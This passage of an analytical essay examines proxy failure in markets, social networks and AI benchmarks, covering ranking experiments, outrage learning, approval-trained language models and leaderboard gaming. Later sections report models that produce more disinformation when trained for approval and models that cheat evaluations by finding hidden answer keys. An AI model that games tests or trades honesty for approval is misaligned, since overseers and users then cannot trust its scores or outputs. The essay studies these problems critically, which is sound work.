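Customers also have to notice that they were charged and remember it. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to buyers who learn. Suppose a bank's customers face a $20 fee on ten occasions, half of them overlook it at first, and avoiding it takes $5 worth of effort each time. If unaware customers pay n times before they learn, the bank collects an average of $10n per customer and passes it on through gifts or lower charges. An informed customer receives that $10n benefit but puts in $50 worth of effort to avoid the fees. An honest competitor can therefore win customers if people learn after two payments, when the benefit is $20, but not if they need six, when it is $60.

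Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account. They think a particular fee may disappear as people learn about it, but new customers keep arriving, people forget, and banks invent new fees. The StubHub results also suggest that people learn slowly when they buy only occasionally.

Reputation can help where repeat purchase does not, because one guest's bad experience can warn many others. Independent testers such as *Consumer Reports* also warn buyers, though some lack money and others have reasons to give bad advice. Online reviews are cheaper, but their scores can become inflated. All of these work best for qualities that customers can judge after buying. A hotel guest can see a fee on the bill, but a patient taking flecainide after a heart attack could not tell that the drug had raised the risk of death. Repeat purchases can even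 mislead when the product is addictive, since a smoker who buys cigarettes every day may be trying to stop.

Repeat custom and reputation do little to protect people who never buy the product. In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed the usual remedy for harm to third parties, a tax on the harm. If each tonne of a pollutant does $30 of damage, a tax of $30 a tonne makes the company's profit reflect that damage. The company then profits from cutting pollution whenever it can do so for less than $30 a tonne, and selection by profit starts to favour cleaner companies.

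A tax of this kind requires someone to measure the harm, and the measurement can become a new target. A power station's carbon dioxide emissions are fairly easy to estimate from the fuel it burns, but the harm from a misleading advertisement is much harder to price. Governments also compete with one another, so a country that taxes emissions may lose factories to countries that don't. The European Union's carbon border levy is meant to reduce that disadvantage by charging importers of goods such as steel and cement for the emissions from making them.

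## Social networks: likes, reposts and audience approval

People who post on social networks compete for attention, and they can see their scores as likes, reposts and followers. Their readers want to know what is going on and, in politics, to get a fair picture of what other people think, but a popular post may help with neither. The agents here are the people who post, the evaluators are the users who react to them, and no user can change what the others reward.

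Most large networks also have a ranking algorithm, which decides what each user sees and usually favours posts likely to draw reactions. The company that runs the network is a central optimiser, since it chose the algorithm and can rewrite it. Critics often blame the algorithm for the anger and division on these networks. If they are right, switching it off should remove most of both. Researchers have tried this with simulated and real users.

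### A network of simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network of 500 users. They based each user on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey, and used a language model to expand the respondent's age, income, religion and politics into a biography. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made the users' decisions. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a random user, who could write a post about a news story, repost someone else's post or follow another account.

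Each timeline contained ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers. The program favoured strangers' posts that already had many reposts, as a stand-in for algorithmic amplification. Larooij and Törnberg describe this platform as free of recommendation algorithms, which is not quite accurate, because the basic version includes this crude popularity ranking. Only a later, chronological version removes it.

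Three distortions appeared in the basic version. Users mostly followed people who shared their politics. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which in its usual form is

(E − I) / (E + I)

where E is the number of follows between political groups and I the number within them. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means that about 92% of follows stayed within a group. Attention was also very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. Finally, more partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09).

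Larooij and Törnberg trace all three to how reposts build the network. A repost shows a writer to new readers, some of whom follow that writer and repost in turn. If people mainly repost what provokes them or flatters their side, those reactions also determine which writers become visible later.

The third distortion comes closest to proxy failure, because it suggests that reposts partly reward extremity, but it is also the weakest result. The correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs the correlation was 0.01. Unequal attention would be harmless, or even useful, if the best posts received most of it, but the simulation did not measure whether posts were accurate or worth reading.

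### Six attempted repairs

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes that other researchers had proposed. Four altered which strangers' posts appeared, and two hid information from users.

| Version | Followers of the most-followed user | Reposts of the most-reposted post | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 203 | 243 | |
| Strangers' posts in chronological order | 56 | 57 | Stronger link between extremity and influence |
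| Less weight on popular posts | 132 | 121 | None on political sorting or extremity |
| More posts from political opponents | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| More posts showing empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | Less sorting, weaker link between extremity and influence |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | More following and reposting |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

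Chronological order did the most to spread attention more evenly, because popularity no longer made a post more visible. But users still followed people on their own side, and extreme users gained a larger advantage. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background.

Favouring posts that software scored highly for empathy and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the advantage of extreme users. It moved the E–I index to −0.74, so about 87% of follows were still within a group. It also made attention slightly more unequal, because a narrow set of high-scoring posts took up much of the space. On a real network, people would presumably learn to write in whatever style the software scored highly, and the score would become another proxy that people optimise for.

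Larooij and Törnberg regard their results as upper limits on what such changes could achieve, because they applied each one more aggressively than a company would. This is debatable for the four changes to the feed, because they left the five posts from followed accounts alone, while a company could re-rank the whole timeline.

### How far to trust simulated users

A language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may act out a stereotype. It has learned from a lot of text about partisan hostility, including text from social networks, and could reproduce the pattern without the motives that produce it in people. Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns with two other language models, but those models learned from much the same kind of text. Hiding the biographies is a slightly better check, because political sorting persisted when users could no longer read them before deciding whom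 to follow, though users could still recognise each other's politics from the posts.

Larooij and Törnberg did not try to match the figures of any real platform, and they call their findings a starting point for further work. In their review of the method as a whole, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026), they treat comparison with real behaviour as the main unsolved problem.

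*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) exposed 13,835 simulated users to real posts from Twitter (now X) and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Only one of the three, adding news posts to the feed, could be compared with a similar study of people. The effect was in the same direction in both studies, and similar in size once the researchers adjusted for how much news each had added. This supports using simulated users to predict reactions to a particular post. It is weaker evidence about the networks that form from thousands of such reactions, which Larooij and Törnberg studied.

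### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with real users, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. For three months, some consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the normal ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

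*First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, a summary from the University of Texas at Austin, which co-led the project, reports how much time participants spent on the platforms. The participants were heavy users to begin with. Those with the normal ranking spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Removing the ranking therefore cut the time they spent by about a fifth.

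On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%, from an average of 2.6% to roughly 4.4%. Political content rose by 15%. Uncivil posts, which made up 3.2% of feeds, fell by 43%, and people saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose by 22% and incivility did not fall.

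Meta, which owns both platforms, ranks posts partly by popularity, but its algorithm also demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. Untrustworthy content rose because switching the algorithm off removed this demotion as well as the boost for popular posts.

Facebook's algorithm may have been limiting false claims more than usual during the study. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a letter to *Science* in which five social scientists objected that the study had not accounted for emergency changes to the algorithm after the election. Meta had made them to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a quieter year, the difference between the two feeds might have been smaller.

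None of this detectably changed people's views on issues, their dislike of the other party or their political knowledge. The samples were large enough to detect a shift of about 0.03 standard deviations in dislike of the other party, so a large effect within three months is unlikely. But the experiment changed only the participants' feeds. Their friends still saw ranked feeds, and everyone who wrote the posts was still competing for attention on a ranked network, so the results cannot show what would happen if a platform stopped ranking everyone's feed. The project's leaders add that decades of social media may already have had their effect.

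A later experiment on X did find a change in polarisation. Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* describes how researchers used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Polarisation rose when volunteers saw more posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and fell when they saw fewer. The two findings may be compatible, because the X experiment changed exposure to one kind of post, whereas a chronological feed changes exposure to many kinds at once, and some of those effects could cancel out.

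The Facebook results also give some reason to doubt one of the simulation's findings. In the simulation, chronological order increased the influence of extreme users, but real Facebook users with a chronological feed saw more content from moderate friends. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the simulation measured who gained followers and the Facebook study measured what people saw.

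### Learning from likes

Likes could also change what people write. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to see someone punished. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The rest, who were less political on the whole, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

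Users whose outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual expressed 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. The estimate controls for how much the person tweeted, their recent level of outrage and the feedback on their other tweets. Brady and colleagues accept that the effect is small but argue that it could add up across a network and over time. But outrage would keep growing by 2.5% a day only if feedback doubled every day, and a user who began with 5 likes would then need more than a billion within a month. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, so users may learn most of what their audience likes early on.

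People also copied those around them. Users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and their outrage depended less on feedback. This could partly be because angry people chose to connect with each other. Twitter's ranking algorithm also influenced how many people saw each tweet and could like it, so these data cannot separate the audience's effect from the algorithm's.

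Two experiments, each with 120 participants, addressed both problems. In the first, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. They were asked to collect likes, and outraged tweets earned more. Participants who had seen a mostly outraged feed favoured outrage by about five to one on their first choice, while those shown a neutral feed leaned towards neutral tweets. As the likes came in, both groups shifted towards outrage, and the odds of choosing it rose by about 10% per choice in the neutral group and 4% in the outrage group.

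In the second experiment, participants who had seen a neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post them. Likes can therefore reinforce restraint as readily as anger. On real networks they tend to reinforce anger because moral and emotional posts attract more likes, as earlier studies had found. The experimenters told participants to maximise likes, which real users may care about less, but the participants learned what to post without a ranking algorithm.

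More outrage is not necessarily a failure, since it can deter wrongdoing and help people organise against an injustice, and a network with too little of it might serve its users badly. Brady and colleagues measured what people wrote, not what they felt, and they note that the two may differ online. A later study by Brady, Luo and colleagues, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, compared how outraged Twitter users said they had been when they wrote a message with how outraged other people judged them to be. The readers consistently overestimated the writers' outrage. Someone who judges the public mood from a feed will therefore tend to think that political groups are more hostile to each other than they are, and extra outrage written for likes would make the error worse.

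### Language models trained for approval

Companies and campaigns can now use language models to write for them and train those models on what audiences prefer. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how such training affects honesty. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competitions that leave everyone worse off.

The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles, always with instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers, voters or readers, who commented on both versions and picked one.

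El and Zou trained the models in two ways. The simpler method keeps the version that most of the audience preferred, discards the other and trains the model to produce more text like the winner. Write a for the source, m* for the winning version (including the model's reasoning) and π for the probability that the model assigns to a text. Training then reduces the average of

L = −log π(m* | a)

The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. If tᵢ is the comment from audience member i, and m₁ and m₂ are the two versions, it reduces the average of

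L − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Neither formula has a term for accuracy. The instruction to be faithful is part of the prompt, but training rewards whatever won.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new sources, and used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the texts for problems. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Problem checked | Before training | After training |
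|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The speeches also used populist language more often, and the posts encouraged dangerous behaviour more often. In one example, a news article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

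The paper's summary makes the trade-off sound starker than the full results do. It reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, but does not mention that Llama's disinformation fell. For sales and elections, it pairs gains in approval from one training method or model with increases in dishonesty from another. The disinformation check only looks for numbers that do not appear in the source, so it misses false claims without numbers and flags true figures that the model added.

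The dishonesty that these checks detected cannot account for most of the gain in approval. Llama's share of misleading sales pitches rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if each extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, together they would account for only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives at most 3.1 of 7.5 points. The models seem mainly to have become more persuasive in ways that the checks did not flag, while also producing some more dishonest text.

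These problems also depend on the audience. In the main experiment, the audience personas were short character sketches, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and problems increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of problem. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The models gained at least as much approval on average as before, but problems increased in only 13 of the 20 combinations. Misrepresentation and populism rose with both audiences, whereas election disinformation was unchanged on average with the second.

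In one test, 38 people compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its result with simulated customers. El and Zou treat these choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so their statistics overstate the certainty of the result. The test also didn't cover what happens after a purchase. A real customer who received a phone case in the wrong material could return it and leave a bad review, which is one of the ways deception hurts sellers in a competitive market.

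Whoever trains one of these models is its central optimiser, and could discard winning pitches that contain invented claims before training on the rest. No one has that power over the contest as a whole, because no company controls the audience's taste or its rivals' training. A company that declined to train its model while its rivals trained theirs would be like the untrained versions, which lost between 50.5% and 57.5% of their contests. That disadvantage is modest, but it could matter in a close election. As in other cases of selection without intent, the invented claims spread because they were part of texts that won.

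El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom", but their experiment does not show one. They also set the two trained versions of each model against each other but did not retrain either to beat its rival, so it remains untested whether dishonesty would keep rising over repeated rounds of such retraining. Some outside control exists. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches, though it accepted sales pitches and social media posts. A campaign could get around the refusal by using an open model, as El and Zou did.

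### What ranking adds

By a rough measure, about half of the inequality of attention beyond chance remained in the simulation after Larooij and Törnberg removed the popularity ranking. Even if every follow and repost had gone to a random user or post, some would have collected more than others by luck. With the simulation's averages of 6.9 followers per user and 1.1 reposts per post, chance alone would produce Gini coefficients of about 0.21 for followers and 0.50 for reposts. The coefficients were 0.83 and 0.94 in the basic version, and 0.51 and 0.73 in the chronological version. Part of the remaining inequality may arise because some users post more than others and older posts have had longer to collect reposts.

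Political sorting was just as strong in the chronological version as in the ranked one. This is plausible for real networks too, because people choose whom to follow.

On Facebook, the effect of ranking depended on the type of content. If the 43% fall is a fair guide, ranking accounted for a little under half of the incivility in people's feeds, and the rest came from what their contacts posted. By contrast, ranking limited the untrustworthy content that users spread to one another. Another experiment in the same project supports this. Removing reshared posts cut untrustworthy content by 31%, according to the University of Texas at Austin, whereas removing the ranking had increased it. Reshares also carried a lot of reliable news, and participants who lost them knew less about current events.

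Meta can change its algorithm whenever it wants, but it competes with other companies for people's time. The algorithm may make feeds less civil, yet study participants whose feeds didn't use it spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. A company that switched off ranking while its rivals kept it would risk losing that time to them, along with the advertising revenue it brings.

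## AI development: public benchmarks and leaderboards

A company that builds AI models may likewise lose customers to rivals if it does badly on public tests. A benchmark is a set of tasks marked in a fixed way, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. The goal is AI systems that do useful work well. The agents are the laboratories that build models, and the evaluators are the customers, investors, journalists and researchers who compare them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that laboratories promote new models with coding scores and that companies use the same scores to choose which tools to buy. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores on a single leaderboard.

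A benchmark's owner can change or withdraw it, but cannot decide which benchmarks everyone else looks at. A laboratory may still report its score on a popular benchmark it thinks is poor, because customers could assume that a missing score is a bad one.

### Higher scores without more ability

The simplest way for a score to rise without a matching rise in ability is contamination, where test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. Laboratories train models on enormous amounts of public text and code, and many tests are also public, so some contamination would happen even if nobody cared about the scores. But competing laboratories have little reason to search hard for leaked questions that help their own models.

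A laboratory can also tune a model to the style of a test without having seen the questions. It can choose a favourable setup, since the score also depends on the instructions, tools and memory the model gets. It can also submit many versions and publish only the best result.

The last of these can raise the score even if all the versions are equally good. The table shows how far the best score will exceed its true level on average if each version's score contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

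| Versions submitted | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Picking the model version with the top score also selects for lucky measurement error, which makes this a regressional failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Most of the benefit of testing more versions comes from the first few.

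In practice the versions differ in ability, so choosing the highest-scoring one also has a real benefit. If true ability varies between versions as much as the random error does, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will score about 28 points above the average version. About 14 of those points reflect ability and the rest are luck.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that began as a university project in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores much as chess federations convert the results of games into ratings. On a scale of this kind, a model that leads another by d points has a probability of winning a vote of

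1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately before choosing one to release. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. They also found 16 more from Meta on the Arena's leaderboard for images, and none from any academic laboratory.

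To see how much a second attempt could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model that had performed about equally well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't address the criticism that a company allowed to publish only the higher score benefits from the noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation of the error was about 10 points, as in the table above.

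LMArena's objection to the estimated size of the effect was stronger. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both cannot be right, because testing more versions should add more points. LMArena also objected that they had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would inflate the score by about 11 points, which implies a random error of roughly 5 points per version.

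The excess also shrinks after release as new people vote. Adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, with equal weight, reduces an excess of 11 points to between 5 and 6. But a laboratory gets much of its publicity on the day its model reaches the top, before those votes arrive.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the system was fair. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. Many of the researchers who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

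One dispute between LMArena and Singh and colleagues is mostly about what counts as an open model. LMArena put open models' share of the site at 40.9% and accused its critics of putting it at 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' total rises to 38.6% when it includes models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit private testing to, for example, three versions at a time. LMArena promised a smaller change. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the site would label the winner's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove any boost from lucky votes during testing and still let companies pick their best version.

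### Learning the style of a test

A company that takes part in the Arena also sees the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. The data is useful because some questions repeat. About 7% of those asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from the Arena. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, on 500 difficult questions from the site.

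| Arena data in training | Wins on Arena questions | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's wins on the Arena's questions more than doubled, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, stayed the same or fell slightly. This result is consistent with tuning to a format, although the model may also have become better at conversation, which a multiple-choice test would not measure. LMArena objected that the experiment did not show what human visitors would have preferred, because another AI model had judged the answers.

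*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns of models overfitting to the formats and subjects popular on the Arena. Those formats and subjects are not a fair sample of what people need. Singh and colleagues cite a set of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

### Two coding tests in five months

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bugs from 12 public software projects written in Python. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. Its solution passes if it satisfies hidden tests, most of which the project's programmers wrote when they fixed the bug. Many of the original problems were unclear or unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of them and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Laboratories soon adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability.

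By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, usually hidden tests that rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

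That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could legitimately reach. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, worth about 6 percentage points. One of them required adding an option that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the later version of the software in which that option had appeared.

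OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. The questioning model had the answers and might have revealed them, but OpenAI used a further model to check for this in the worst cases. The audit shows that contamination affected rival laboratories' models as well as OpenAI's, but not how many points each model gained.

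Unfair tests make models look worse than they are, while contamination makes them look better. The unfair tests were there from the beginning, so they are open failure. With both faults present, a higher score was increasingly a sign that a model had seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other laboratories to use SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

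OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, after about five months. Top scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the public tasks were broken.

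If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may be undeserved, because some tests were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass them. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. A model may also pass by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering it from training.

No single test has become the standard. OpenAI asked for new tests written by experienced programmers specifically to evaluate models, rather than adapted from old bug reports. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported results on several tests, including DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, compared with 72.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

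### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the aim, and their score depends on how many moves they need compared with human players. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and controls what it can remember.

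The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model using it has to select which notes to carry from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

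| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points. With the adapter, going from no reasoning to maximum effort raised it by only 2 points. The best result with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard result.

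OpenAI had already argued that ARC's usual setup understated what its models could do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI employees, explains that the harness then in use deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% under these conditions and 38.3% with the memory features that OpenAI uses in its own products.

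Both setups are defensible. A customer considering Astra will probably have the memory features switched on, so the adapter is closer to what they would get, while someone comparing laboratories needs the same conditions for every model. ARC Prize now plans to report both results, clearly labelled.

Comparing scores across the two setups is misleading. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra's score came from the other one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's earlier coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

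Other developers can build harnesses too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, which has 30.16% on the official leaderboard. But the Strands harness let the model write and run its own programs, and the test covered 25 games, apparently the public ones that anyone can study in advance. The leaderboard uses games that ARC Prize does not publish.

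Small choices about which results to report also add up. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed several scores in its announcement after publishing it. TNW reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches the adapter's result at maximum effort. The published figure matches the best of the six results. Not every change favoured Astra, and OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. That is a fair explanation for the changes, but such variation also lets a developer raise its score by choosing which result to publish.

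### Real progress behind inflated scores

Astra's rise on the Standard harness is hard to attribute to its setup, since Sol faced the unpublished games with the same kind of harness. There is also evidence from outside the usual tests. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, measures how often AI agents can complete jobs from freelance websites to an acceptable standard. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the best agents' success rate rose from 2.5% to about a fifth in a year. Laboratories could still optimise for these jobs, but the jobs are much closer to the goal than multiple-choice questions.

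Unsolved mathematical problems are stronger evidence still, because no answer exists for a model to memorise and mathematicians can check a proof. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve others. A company can choose which successes to announce, so a list of solved problems is poor evidence of how often a model fails, but this selection doesn't affect whether each proof is correct.

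Broad indices average the results of many tests, which limits the effect of any one misleading result. If one of ten equally weighted tests rises by 20 points through contamination, the index rises by only 2. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, Astra at first scored 61, the same as Sol, according to TNW. Astra made far fewer factual errors than Sol but did worse in several other areas. Although Astra was much better than Sol at unfamiliar puzzles, it was about level with Sol on average, which a customer could not have learned from either ARC-AGI-3 score.

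### Hidden questions, outside testers and suspicious users

Keeping questions secret is the most direct protection against contamination, but a tester usually has to send them to the laboratory's own computers to get answers, so the laboratory could collect them. The Chinese company MiniMax has been accused of doing this, though the accusation is unproven. Artificial Analysis has published only 600 of the roughly 6,000 questions in its knowledge test. In October 2026 a user called Binkg noticed how well a new MiniMax model did on the test and suggested that the company had collected the hidden questions while Artificial Analysis was testing an earlier model.

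Binkg slightly altered one of the published questions so that the correct answer changed. TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* reports that the other models got it right, while MiniMax's model gave the answer to the original question. The result does not show that any hidden questions leaked, because a model could have learned the original answer from the internet.

Outside testers also protect against selective or false reporting. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran the current models itself, using the same simple software for each, an approach Willison (2026) welcomed in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS says it reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4. Such checks show that a laboratory did not invent a number or depend on an unusual setup. They cannot detect contamination, because a model that has memorised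 an answer will give it to any tester.

AI companies sometimes fund the organisations that test their models. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which OpenAI's o3 scored about 25% and earlier models less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the test's development, and that Epoch AI did not disclose this until the day OpenAI presented o3. This gave outsiders less reason to trust o3's score, although the report does not show that the score was false.

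Users catch some problems that testers miss. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version that differed from the public one. Customers can also try a model on their own work and cancel their subscription if it disappoints them.

Some testers have begun to measure how often models cheat by using a shortcut to get a high score, such as looking up a hidden answer key, instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan, in which the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Laboratories now have a reason to lower these rates too, which they could do either by making models more honest or by making their shortcuts harder to detect.

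Better disclosure would help with the choice of setup. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that laboratories publish coding scores with too little information about how they obtained them. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked questions, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on a cleaned-up set of tasks. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but can be repaired, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

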